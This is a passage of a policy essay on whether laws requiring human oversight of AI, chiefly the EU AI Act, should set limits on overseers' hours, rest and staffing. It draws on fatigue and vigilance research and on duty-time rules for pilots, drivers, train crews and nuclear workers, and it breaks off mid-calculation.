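# Whether laws on human oversight of AI should set fatigue and staffing requirements

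## What AI overseers do and how fatigue affects them

Human oversight of AI means assigning people, called overseers, to monitor an AI system or review its outputs, with the power to override or stop it. Some laws now require this. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires it for "high-risk" systems, which are subject to the Act's main safety duties.

Suppose a hospital runs a high-risk system in its intensive care unit overnight. The software monitors patients' readings and alerts staff when it predicts that someone will deteriorate, and a clinician must be able to overrule it. At four in the morning, that clinician may be fifteen hours into a shift, have slept only four hours beforehand and be covering thirty beds. The Act sets no numerical limits on hours, rest or workload, although general employment law may restrict some of these. Airline pilots, lorry drivers and nuclear plant operators,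 by contrast, work under detailed rules on hours and rest.

Lawmakers could write similar numbers into AI law, require organisations to manage their overseers' fatigue and document the results, or rely on existing law. The choice depends partly on what overseers do during a shift, because fatigue impairs some kinds of work more than others.

### Three kinds of oversight work

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns someone to monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce risk. The monitoring can be continuous, scheduled or triggered by an event.

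In continuous monitoring, a person watches a running system throughout a shift. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give the example of a warehouse safety operator who watches camera feeds and summary figures on a dashboard while robots navigate and pick items on their own. The operator must be ready to step in, but on a good night never needs to. Gaube and colleagues count such long passive stretches among the main difficulties of oversight, because people are bad at staying vigilant through them.

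In alert-triggered intervention, the overseer acts when the system or another tool raises an alert. Baum and Laux again use the example of the intensive care clinician, who decides whether to act on an alert and can change the order in which patients get attention or adjust the alarm thresholds. They also expect the clinician to notice when the system has missed a dangerous pattern, so even this job involves some watching.

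Case review means checking individual outputs or decisions, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on a patient's scan. Reviewers may see every output or only a sample, as Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a research seminar. Baum and Laux would treat a compulsory sign-off as part of the decision process and reserve the word "oversight" for someone outside it. This distinction hardly matters for fatigue, since a tired radiologist can overlook a bleed in either role. Timing matters more, because the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) can leave a check on yesterday's decisions until the morning but needs someone awake to oversee robots that move at 4 a.m.

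### Where fatigue comes from

Fatigue is a reduced ability to perform. It can come from too little sleep, the time of day, many hours awake or a long unbroken spell on one task. A night shift may combine all of these, but a rule that addresses one cause may not address the others.

A single short night of sleep measurably harms attention. *Impact of one night of sleep restriction on sleepiness and cognitive function* (2024) pools 44 studies in which people had two to six hours to sleep. Their lapses (very slow or missing responses) on ten-minute attention tests rose by 0.49 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average short sleeper lapses more often than about 69% of rested people. The pooled results show no significant effect on working memory or on how fast people choose between responses.

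Time of day has a separate effect, with reaction time, visual search and short-term memory all worse at night. Rogers (2004), in *Work Hour Regulation in Safety-Sensitive Industries*, a review written for the US Institute of Medicine, describes a survey in which 32.4 percent of night-shift nurses fell asleep during a night shift at least once a week. In a small study of 15 French nurses who wore sensors on night duty, only 4 stayed awake throughout, and the others slept for an average of 86 minutes.

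Time awake also affects performance. In one experiment that Rogers reports, performance held roughly steady for the first 17 hours after waking, then fell linearly to its lowest point after 25 to 27 hours. Other laboratory studies in the same review found that going 20 to 25 hours without sleep impaired people about as much as a blood alcohol level of 0.10 percent. An overseer who gets up at 7 a.m. and starts work at 10 p.m. passes the 17-hour mark at midnight, two hours into the shift.

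On a real night shift, these causes occur together. Night work shortens sleep, as *How to schedule night shift work in order to reduce health and safety risks* notes, so a worker who is awake at the wrong hour is usually short of sleep too. Researchers can separate the causes in a laboratory by putting volunteers on a schedule that the body clock cannot follow. In one such experiment, *Young adults are more vulnerable to chronic sleep deficiency*, lapses increased with hours awake and with each successive cycle of the schedule, and the phase of the body clock had a separate effect.

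Fatigue impairs some tasks more than others. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) combined 70 articles on people who had gone without sleep for up to 48 hours. The largest effect was on lapses in simple attention, at 0.78 standard deviations. The effect on reasoning accuracy was 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. One explanation Lim and Dinges discuss is that dull tasks suffer most because people have to make an effort to pay attention to them, while interesting tasks hold attention by themselves.

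This suggests that the warehouse operator is at more risk than the radiologist puzzling over a difficult scan, though some evidence points to a less clear division. In the experiment with the 17-hour threshold, performance on the most complex test, grammatical reasoning, was impaired after 20.3 hours awake, while accuracy on the vigilance test was not impaired until 22.3 hours. I would not base a rule on one experiment against 70 articles, but it is a reason not to exempt difficult work. Much case review is also not difficult in that sense and is close to a vigilance task, as when a radiologist reads the two-hundredth normal scan of the night.

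Overseers cannot be relied on to report when fatigue is impairing their work. People feel sleepier after a short night, but Rogers finds that they usually do not recognise how sleep loss affects their work until the effects are severe. Training, motivation and professionalism do not make up for the lost performance. One nurse, whose employer regularly required 16-hour double shifts, described walking between babies' beds at about 4 a.m. and stopping, having "completely" forgotten why.

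### The vigilance decrement

Time on task is the source of fatigue that most directly affects monitoring, because it affects even people who are rested and working in the daytime. Psychologists have studied it since 1948, when Norman Mackworth published experiments on people watching for rare signals. In his best-known test, a pointer moved around a clock-like dial in single steps, and watchers had to report its occasional double steps. Detection was clearly worse after the first half hour. This decline in detecting rare signals as a watch goes on is called the vigilance decrement.

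Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the research since then. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, an interruption such as a telephone call, or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. Klein and Feltmate also summarise a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions, in which See and colleagues found that people's ability to tell signals from non-signals fell by an average of 0.71 standardised units between the first and last parts of a watch. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a single study in which detection fell by 15 percent during 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

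Researchers disagree about what declines. The usual framework is signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for missing a signal. One is low sensitivity: signals and non-signals look too much alike. The other is a strict criterion: the watcher wants stronger evidence before reporting anything. Sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of signals that the watcher reports, F is the share of non-signals that the watcher wrongly reports, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve.

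Suppose an overseer starts the night by catching 84 percent of faults and raising false alarms on 16 percent of normal events, which gives a d′ of about 2. Two hours later, the overseer catches only 69 percent of faults. If false alarms have dropped to 7 percent, d′ is still about 2 and the overseer has only become more reluctant to raise an alarm. If false alarms have risen to 31 percent, d′ has halved and the overseer has become worse at telling faults from normal events. The catch rate is the same in both cases, but many experiments record little else, a practice that *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* criticises.

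See and colleagues took their result as evidence that sensitivity really does fall across many kinds of task. Thomson and colleagues later objected that watchers in modern experiments raise almost no false alarms from the start. When the false alarm rate is too close to zero to fall further, a stricter criterion lowers the calculated sensitivity even if true sensitivity hasn't changed. A third possibility is that watchers stop looking for a while and miss whatever happens. Klein and Feltmate accept that both low false alarm rates and these lapses can make sensitivity appear to fall when it hasn't, but they reject the conclusion that it never falls.

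The dispute matters less to lawmakers than to psychologists, because the fault goes unreported whichever account is right, and breaks helped in experiments long before anyone had settled why. The reliance on artificial tasks for most of the evidence is a harder problem. Klein and Feltmate themselves advise caution in applying this evidence to work unlike those tasks, which is why field studies of baggage screeners and of radiologists reading films matter so much to the argument about AI overseers.

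### What a law can regulate

A law on working conditions can limit working hours, guarantee rest between shifts, limit unbroken time on a task, or set the number of staff or each person's workload. An employer can comply with a rule on one of these and still leave an overseer unfit to do the job.

A limit on hours usually caps the duty period, the time from reporting for work to release from it. It is meant to reduce the errors that build up towards the end of a long shift. Matre, Skogstad and colleagues (2021), in *Safety incidents associated with extended working hours*, found 24 percent more accidents, injuries and similar incidents among people who worked more than 12 hours a day than among those who worked 8 or fewer. They found no clear increase when they compared everyone who worked more than 8 hours with everyone who worked 8 or fewer, and they rated the certainty of the evidence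 as low. Another systematic review, *Shift and night work and long working hours*, estimates that the risk at around 12 hours is twice the risk at 8. Both reviews link longer days to higher risk, but their estimates of the increase, 24 percent and 100 percent, are far apart for anyone who has to set a limit.

Limiting shift length also does not limit how long an overseer has been awake. An overseer who gets up at 7 a.m. and starts an ordinary eight-hour shift at 10 p.m. will finish at 6 a.m., after 23 hours without sleep.

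Minimum rest between shifts is meant to prevent sleep loss. Most adults need six to eight hours of sleep to function adequately at work, according to Rogers, and a gap of eight hours or less must also include the commute both ways and everything a person does at home. At the time of the review, experts recommended or regulators already required intervals of 10 to 16 hours for many transport workers. An overseer working eight-hour shifts with eight hours between them would be short of sleep within days without ever breaking a 12-hour limit on shifts.

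Neither rule addresses the vigilance decrement. A well-rested operator who starts watching the warehouse dashboard at nine may already be missing things by ten. The remedy is to limit unbroken time at the screen, with a break or a different task afterwards. This limit best suits continuous monitoring. It also suits a fast queue of near-identical cases, but it makes little sense for a clinician who answers four alerts in a night.

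A staffing requirement is a legal duty to have enough people, whether the law states it as a number, a ratio, a workload cap or a general standard. It directly targets overload, which can cause errors even when people are not tired. A rested radiologist with one minute for each report will miss things they would catch in five. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, and rest does not fix that problem. The sensible unit of workload depends on the job. It might be the number of robots for a monitor, alerts for a clinician, or cases per hour for a reviewer.

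Staffing also affects whether the other rules are workable, since an operator can take a break only if somebody else takes over the screen. Rogers describes hospital managers who covered staffing gaps with compulsory overtime, sometimes with less than an hour's notice. Rogers also describes two outbreaks of *Staphylococcus aureus* in hospitals that had too few nurses for an unexpected rise in patients. Investigators found that tired, stressed nurses had skipped or rushed steps in sterile procedures. Those cases cannot show how much of the harm came from fatigue and how much from workload, because the shortage of staff produced both.

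None of these rules removes the effect of the time of day. Unless the deployer switches the system off at night, somebody has to oversee it during the hours when people perform worst. A law can require shorter night shifts, more frequent breaks or a second person on duty, each of which takes more staff.

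## What AI oversight laws say about hours, rest and staffing

The EU AI Act sets no numerical limits on hours or rest. Any argument that it already protects against tired overseers therefore has to depend on general words such as "effectively" and "necessary support". The Act specifies a number of people in only one case, for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features.

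Article 14 sets design requirements for high-risk systems, Article 26 sets duties for deployers, and Article 13 covers the instructions that providers give deployers. None of them applies yet. Most of the high-risk rules were to start in August 2026, but in July lawmakers adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and border control, and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The intensive care software in the earlier example would normally be a medical device, so the hospital probably has until 2028.

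The Omnibus changed the timetable but did not amend the oversight article. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text consolidated to 27 July 2026, marks amended passages elsewhere in the Act but none in this article.

### Duties on providers and deployers

Article 14(1) requires the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under Article 14(2), this oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's risk, autonomy and context. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as an alarm that sounds when an operator has not touched the controls for ten minutes. It can also identify a measure for the deployer to carry out,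 such as relieving the operator every half hour. A provider could therefore set a rule on breaks or staffing, but the Act does not expressly require it to.

Article 14(4) requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret the output, overrule it and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A clinician at the end of a fifteen-hour shift could meet all these requirements because they had done the training and had a stop button within reach.

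Under Article 13, the provider's instructions for use must describe the oversight measures. They must also state the computing power and hardware the system needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance. The provider has no matching duty to state how many people it takes to oversee the system, how long one person can watch it or how many alerts one person can handle. A hospital may therefore not learn from the instructions how many clinicians to roster. The provider could often help with this, because it can measure how often the system raises alerts before selling it.

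Article 26(1) requires the deployer to follow those instructions. Article 26(2) requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them "the necessary support". Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. It also keeps the deployer's other legal duties in place, including those under general working-time law.

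*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes a weakness in this division of labour. The provider has to make overseers aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, under conditions the deployer controls. The paper traces this mismatch to EU product safety law, which concentrates on whoever makes the product. The mismatch is worse for fatigue, because a provider can redesign a screen that encourages people to click "accept" but has no say over whether a hospital rosters a doctor for fifteen hours.

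The Act's oversight rules also exclude some products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that only a few provisions apply to AI in the products listed in Section B of Annex I, which include aircraft, trains and road vehicles. Articles 14 and 26 are not among them. For other regulated products, a new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit the provider's duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where the product's own safety law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the details. Article 26 is not among the articles it may limit, so a hospital would keep its duties to its overseers even if the device maker lost some of its own.

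### The two-person check

The EU AI Act sets a minimum number of people only in Article 14(5), which covers remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces filmed in a railway station with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police forces and border agencies are the most obvious users of these systems, so the exception could cover much of their use.

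Even where the two-person check applies, it sets the number of people who must confirm each match but doesn't set the size of the team, so the same two reviewers could confirm matches all night without a break. The Act's recitals also allow the person operating the system to be one of the two.

A second reviewer helps most when the two people make their mistakes at different times. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10 percent of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will wrongly confirm a false match 1 percent of the time. Now suppose the 10 percent is an average of 2 percent in the first half of the night and 18 percent in the second, when both reviewers are tired. The joint error rate over the whole night is then

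(0.02² + 0.18²) / 2 = 1.64 percent

If the deployer staggers the shifts so that one reviewer is always fresh while the other is tired, the error rate is 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.36 percent. These figures are invented, and real reviewers would not divide so neatly into fresh and tired. But the number of reviewers is the same in both cases, so the more than fourfold difference in the error rate comes only from the shift schedule, which Article 14(5) does not regulate.

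### Whether the existing wording implies rest and enough staff

A provider or deployer could still break the Act by neglecting fatigue if the Act's general wording is broad enough to cover it. No authority or court can have applied that wording to a deployer yet, so the answer has to come from the text.

"Effectively overseen", in Article 14(1), describes a property of the system. The provider must build something that people can oversee effectively, much as a carmaker must build a car that people can drive safely. This reading makes it somewhat harder for providers to rely on long unbroken watches. Suppose a provider sells software that controls the pressure in a gas network and relies on one person watching a display for eight hours to catch rare faults. Given the vigilance decrement, the provider would struggle to show that anybody can oversee this system effectively. The system would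 need better alarms, or instructions for the deployer to relieve the operator regularly.

The phrase does much less to address lost sleep, because the provider can reply that a rested person could oversee the system well and that the deployer chose to roster a tired one. Article 14(2) also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but tired oversight doesn't fit that category, even though short-staffed night shifts are easy to foresee. The Act defines misuse as use that departs from the system's intended purpose, and a tired clinician who responds to alerts is using the software as intended.

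A provider could set limits on hours and staffing in its instructions, because the definition of intended purpose in the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces includes the "conditions of use" that the provider specifies. If the instructions set a maximum watch of two hours, an eight-hour watch would depart from the intended purpose and breach the deployer's duty to follow instructions. The provider could then point to its instructions if something went wrong. However, a product that requires four operators is harder to sell than a rival that has no staffing requirement in its instructions.

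The duty to give overseers "necessary support", in Article 26(2), is the better basis for fatigue and staffing requirements because it binds the organisation that draws up the roster. The Act does not define the term. It could mean only technical help and managers who back an overseer's decision to stop the system. It could also include enough time and enough colleagues, since support is inadequate if the overseer still cannot do the job.

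The wider reading is hard to reject in extreme cases. If the clinician covering thirty beds gets one alert an hour from each bed, and each alert takes three minutes, the alerts create 90 minutes of work every hour. One person cannot do that, however well rested, so an authority could call the support inadequate without relying on any theory of fatigue.

Less extreme cases are harder. If each bed produces an alert every two hours, the work comes to 45 minutes an hour and one clinician can keep up on average. Alerts do not arrive evenly, though. In the standard model of a single queue, with random arrivals and handling times that vary exponentially around three minutes, an alert waits

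W = ρs / (1 − ρ) = (0.75 × 3) / 0.25 = 9 minutes

before the clinician turns to it. Here ρ is the share of time that the clinician is busy and s is the average handling time. A second clinician would cut the average wait to about half a minute. Whether nine minutes is acceptable depends on what the alerts are about, but the hospital can do this calculation, and so can an inspector. Deployers must keep the logs that a system generates automatically, where they control them, for at least six months.

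No similar calculation shows how much rest is necessary. An inspector could reasonably call the support inadequate if a clinician had been on duty for fifteen hours after four hours' sleep, but would be guessing if it were ten hours after six hours' sleep.

Deployers have good arguments for a narrower reading. Laux and Ruschemeier note that automation bias is the only psychological bias named in the Act. A deployer could argue that lawmakers considered human weakness and named only this example, so they did not mean to regulate fatigue as well. In the same year, lawmakers included an explicit staffing duty in the Platform Work Directive but not in this Act. Article 26(3) also protects the deployer's freedom to organise its resources.

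The last argument is weaker than it seems. Article 26(3) lets deployers choose how to carry out oversight, for example with three short shifts or two long ones with relief staff, but it would be odd to read it as letting them choose an arrangement that cannot work. That reading would leave Article 26(2) with no effect. The most defensible reading is that the Act already requires enough people for the expected workload and rules out rosters so exhausting that no one could do the job. It sets no limit for the rosters in between, which are the ones most employers argue about.

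Penalties for breaching Article 26 can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, so the uncertainty matters to both deployers and authorities. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities to have trouble proving automation bias, partly because nobody may know what the unbiased decision would have been. Fatigue is easier to document because a roster records how long someone worked. But the authority would still have to show that those hours made the support inadequate, and the law gives no figure for comparison.

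National parliaments can act without waiting for that case, because Article 2(11) allows member states to keep or introduce rules "more favourable to workers" on employers' use of AI. A limit on overseers' hours would fit this provision most easily if a parliament framed it as protection for the overseers. A limit meant mainly to protect patients or travellers might need another legal basis.

### The draft standard and official guidance

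A technical standard could supply some of the missing detail. The European standards bodies are writing standards for the Act's high-risk requirements. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has a clause titled "Overload and conflict". The contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the edition of the draft published by the German standards institute DIN, puts the clause on page 15, along with the clause on reviewing oversight assignments and the start of the part on types of oversight measure. The overload clause can therefore hardly be longer than a few short paragraphs. Judging by its title, it is more likely to cover too many alerts or competing tasks than too little sleep. No heading in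 the list mentions fatigue, hours, rest or staffing, and both parts of the clause on "Automation bias and human factors" are about automation bias.

The draft's structure would suit more specific rules. It has separate clauses for retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring, so the committee could limit how long overseers monitor without a break and leave the other two types of oversight unaffected. Another clause covers how quickly an overseer must react, which a provider would need to know to work out how many people an alert system requires. For biometric systems, a further clause covers the independence of reviewers, and the committee could add a rule on staggered shifts there.

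The text is still a draft after the public enquiry of October 2026, and the committee can reword it before a final vote. The document is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the notice of the draft from the British standards body BSI. It would therefore affect a hospital's rosters mainly through the measures that a provider asks its customers to carry out.

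National guidance has so far followed the Act's emphasis. Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA) revised its non-binding guide to Article 14 in December 2025. AESIA (2025) groups its recommended measures under system design, interfaces, governance, deliberate errors and levels of human involvement. The governance advice covers which professions should take part, what training they need and how to manage risk, but not how many people should be on duty.

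AESIA suggests that providers build in a mode that produces wrong outputs on purpose, to test whether people notice them. It proposes this as a test of overconfidence, but the mode could also help with fatigue. A deployer could run the test at 10 a.m. and at 4 a.m., or in the first and last hours of a shift, and compare the share of errors caught. That would give it evidence about its own overseers, which no laboratory study can provide.

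The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, has gone further than either the Act or the Spanish guide. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing on human oversight of automated decisions, lists "healthy working hours" among the conditions for effective oversight, along with stable contracts and fair wages. It also advises organisations to give overseers enough time for each review, and more where the decision needs judgement. For example, checking that a photograph shows somebody driving takes less time than deciding whether the driver has committed an offence. The EDPS states that the briefing does not offer a legal interpretation.

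The briefing's examples are mostly about workload. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the result, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff passed many notices without proper review because managers set volume targets. Content moderators at social media companies' subcontractors may have seconds to judge a post. These cases show nominal oversight failing under heavy workloads, though in Poland the lack of training and managers' opposition to overrides might have been enough to cause the failure. The briefing gives no figures for the hours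 these people worked.

In 2026 the EDPS turned the briefing into a list of questions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It covers a maximum workload quota for each shift, rotation between tasks, and "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. It also covers whether operators have other tasks while overseeing the system, whether more than one person independently checks high-impact decisions, and whether someone regularly inserts simulated anomalies and records how quickly and accurately operators respond.

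Of the official documents on AI oversight discussed here, this one gives the most practical detail about overseers' working conditions, but it contains no figures for them. An institution can tick the box on quotas whether its quota is 50 cases or 500. The list doesn't cover shift length, rest between shifts or night work. It includes rotation as a way to stop operators becoming habituated to the system. Rotation would also break up long periods of monitoring, provided the next task isn't more screen work.

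The checklist is a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions, and the EDPS states that it is not a formal compliance test. It may still carry some informal weight, because the EDPS supervises EU institutions' use of AI under the AI Act, as national authorities do elsewhere. An institution that left every workload box empty could find that hard to explain if the EDPS later investigated a failure of oversight.

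### Laws closer to a staffing duty

The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, contains an explicit staffing duty, which the AI Act lacks. It covers businesses such as ride-hailing and food delivery platforms, which use software to allocate work, monitor workers and suspend accounts. Article 10 requires member states to make platforms provide "sufficient human resources" to oversee and evaluate how automated decisions affect the people who work through the platforms. Overseers must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the authority to override decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal for doing it. Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account.

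"Sufficient" is vague, but an inspector can still measure staffing against it. If software proposes 400 suspensions a day and a fair review of each takes 15 minutes, the platform needs 100 hours of reviewers' time every day, or more than twelve people working eight hours without a break. A platform that employs three reviewers would have to explain how they handle that workload.

The duty does not cover rest, so a platform could employ plenty of reviewers and put all of them on twelve-hour night shifts. Directives also do not bind companies directly. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this one into national law, and each can define "sufficient" more closely or copy the word.

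Colorado addresses the issue through the time a reviewer has. The state's law on automated decision-making, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. The law covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care. The Attorney General adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026.

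*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruitment newsletter, quotes the adopted text. If software produces a score, rank or recommendation about a person and the organisation looks at it before or during the decision, the rules presume that the output influenced the decision. The organisation can rebut this with evidence that the person who decided independently analysed substantial other information, had the authority and expertise to do so, and "had the time reasonably necessary". A record of decisions that went against the software's output also helps.

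In the rules' hiring example, a manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees the AI scores can probably rebut the presumption by documenting that review, but a manager who just hires the top name on the list cannot. Time would matter in the many cases between these. A recruiter who reviews 200 applications in two hours averages 36 seconds on each, and the employer would struggle to present that as an independent analysis.

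The time a reviewer spends is therefore evidence of whether the law covers a decision, and spending too little is not itself a breach. An employer with rushed recruiters falls under the Act and has to give notices, explain rejections and offer human review, but it may avoid those duties for decisions it can prove were carefully reviewed. This encourages organisations to give reviewers enough time only if they would rather avoid the Act than comply with it. California's rules, which start on the same day, work in a similar way but do not count time. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a system falls outside those rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

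Colorado comes closer to a real staffing requirement when a rejected person asks for a human to reconsider. Staney reports that the organisation must confirm the request within 10 days and complete the review within 45, without help from AI. An organisation that receives many requests can meet those deadlines only with enough reviewers. The law firm Seyfarth described the August draft of this part as turning human review into a "staffed, documented process", with a trained reviewer who, where feasible, is independent of the original decision-maker. But the statute requires review only where commercially reasonable, so an employer could argue that the extra staff would cost too much.

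Most employers do not yet treat this kind of checking as work that needs its own hours. Staney cites a survey of nearly 5,000 workers in which 59 percent of those who used several AI systems said delegating to and managing them was a meaningful part of their job. Only 24 percent said it was in their job description or performance goals. An employer that has never listed the task probably does not record how long people spend on it.

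Nobody can enforce the Colorado rules at present, so it is uncertain how much pressure they will exert. xAI sued over the earlier version of the law, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI and the Attorney General. The National Law Review notes that the new statute makes many of xAI's claims moot. On 3 December, the suspension was still in place and the adopted rules were not yet final. The suspension will last until two weeks after the judge rules. Once it ends, only the Attorney General can bring a case, and organisations have 60 days to correct a violation.

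The Attorney General has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding and that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect, and named meaningful human review among the obligations with the greatest impact.

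## Duty-time rules in transport and nuclear power

Transport and nuclear regulators set numerical requirements for working conditions that AI laws address only in general terms. The main examples are the rules for airline pilots and lorry drivers in the US and the EU, and for freight train crews and nuclear plant workers in the US. All these rules limit hours and guarantee rest, but they differ in which hours they count, and only the pilots' limits change with the time of day.

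### The limits compared

The American pilot rules are in Part 117 of the federal aviation regulations and the European ones are in Regulation 965/2012. Both limit the flight duty period, which runs from when a pilot reports for work until the aircraft parks after its last flight. The table gives the limits for crews without relief pilots.

| Workers | Maximum duty | Minimum rest | Weekly and longer limits | Main exceptions |
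|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airline pilots (passenger flights) | 9 to 14 hours of flight duty, with 8 or 9 hours of flying | 10 hours, with a chance of 8 hours' unbroken sleep | 60 hours of flight duty in 7 days; 30 hours off in every 7 days | Up to 2 more hours for unforeseen problems |
| EU airline pilots | 9 to 13 hours of flight duty | As long as the previous duty, and at least 12 hours at home base or 10 away | 60 hours of duty in 7 days; regular 36-hour rests that include two nights | 1 more hour, planned, twice a week; up to 2 more at the captain's discretion |
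| US lorry drivers | 11 hours of driving, within 14 hours of starting work | 10 hours | No driving after 60 hours on duty in 7 days, or 70 in 8 | 2 more hours in unexpected bad conditions; lighter rules for short trips |
| EU lorry drivers | 9 hours of driving, or 10 twice a week | 11 hours, or 9 up to three times between weekly rests | 56 hours of driving in a week and 90 in two; weekly rest of 45 hours, sometimes 24 | 1 or 2 more hours to get home for a weekly rest |
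| US freight train crews | 12 hours | 10 hours undisturbed | 276 hours a month; 48 hours off after starting work on 6 days in a row | 4 more hours for crews of emergency relief trains |
| US nuclear plant workers | 16 hours in 24, and 26 in 48 | 10 hours, or 8 at some changes of schedule | 72 hours in 7 days; an average of 54 a week, or a minimum number of days off | Waivers, plant shutdowns for maintenance, emergencies |

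The road rules mainly limit driving. An American driver who has been on duty for 14 hours must stop driving but may still unload the lorry, because Part 395 of the federal motor carrier regulations does not cap other work. EU Regulation 561/2006 closes most of this gap indirectly by requiring drivers to complete 11 hours' rest within the 24 hours after their previous rest ended, which leaves at most 13 hours for driving and other work.

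Under American railway law, a freight crew that reaches 12 hours on duty while out on the line has to stop and wait to be picked up. The wait and the journey back, which railway workers call "limbo time", count as neither duty nor rest. Congress limited this time in 2008, but a crew can still get home long after its twelfth hour.

The pilots' limits depend on when work starts. Under Part 117, a crew flying one or two flights may be on duty for 14 hours when starting at 10 a.m., 10 hours when starting at 11 p.m. and 9 hours when starting just after midnight. The EU limit for the same number of flights is 13 hours for a morning start and 11 hours for a night start. The other rules in the table allow as many hours at night as by day, even though people perform worse at night.

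Only the road rules limit unbroken time at the controls. EU drivers must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving, and American drivers must stop driving for 30 minutes after eight hours. Even the EU limit is nine times as long as the half hour in which Mackworth's watchers began to miss signals. The comparison is rough because driving demands more activity than watching a dial, but copying any of these rules into AI law would do little to reduce the vigilance decrement.

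### Whom the nuclear rule covers and which hours it counts

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the nuclear rule, Subpart I of Part 26 of the federal energy regulations, in 2008 to replace guidance. The rule applies to people based on their duties, regardless of job title. According to guidance to plants from NEI, the industry's trade body, these duties include operating equipment that is significant for safety, directing that work on site, and certain chemistry and radiation duties on the emergency crew. The rule also covers some fire brigade members, maintenance workers and security staff.

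The NRC's limits on working hours don't cover engineers who only do calculations. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers* explains that a second engineer must check such work and a third person approve it, so others can catch a tired engineer's mistake. The NRC narrowed the rule to people whose mistakes could do harm more directly. By the same reasoning, an AI law would cover a warehouse operator who watches moving robots before it covered a reviewer whose decisions a colleague checks the next morning.

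Section 26.205 sets limits on work hours and explains how to count them. According to eCFR's *Work hours*, the official online text as of July 2026, the count includes all time spent on duties for the plant's operating company. Meal breaks and rest periods count unless the worker has a reasonable opportunity and a suitable place to sleep. The company may leave out the time needed for shift handovers, but not time spent waiting for a late colleague.

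Once someone takes up a covered duty, their other work for the same company also counts toward the hour limit. A technician who spends six hours on paperwork and then moves to the control room has already used six of the allowed hours. A similar provision in AI law would matter in the intensive care example, where a clinician may spend only a few minutes of a fifteen-hour shift on the software's alerts. If the law counted only those minutes, a tired clinician would never reach the limit.

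The nuclear rules, however, count only hours worked for the company. They leave out any hours a worker spends driving a taxi before a night shift at the plant. The American lorry rules are stricter, because a driver's on-duty time includes paid work for any employer. The same issue would arise with freelance reviewers, who may work for several platforms in one day.

### One week under the nuclear limits

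Suppose a reactor operator returns from a week's leave and is scheduled to work from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. Monday to Thursday and on Saturday, a total of 60 hours. The operator would work at most 12 hours in any 24-hour period and 24 in any 48-hour period, within the limits of 16 and 26. The operator has at least 12 hours off between shifts, and the 36 hours off from Thursday evening to Saturday morning satisfy the requirement for a 34-hour break in any nine days.

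On Tuesday evening the next operator fails to arrive, and the manager asks the first one to stay until 11 p.m. The 24-hour limit would allow this 16-hour day. But the 48 hours from Monday morning would then contain

12 + 16 = 28 hours

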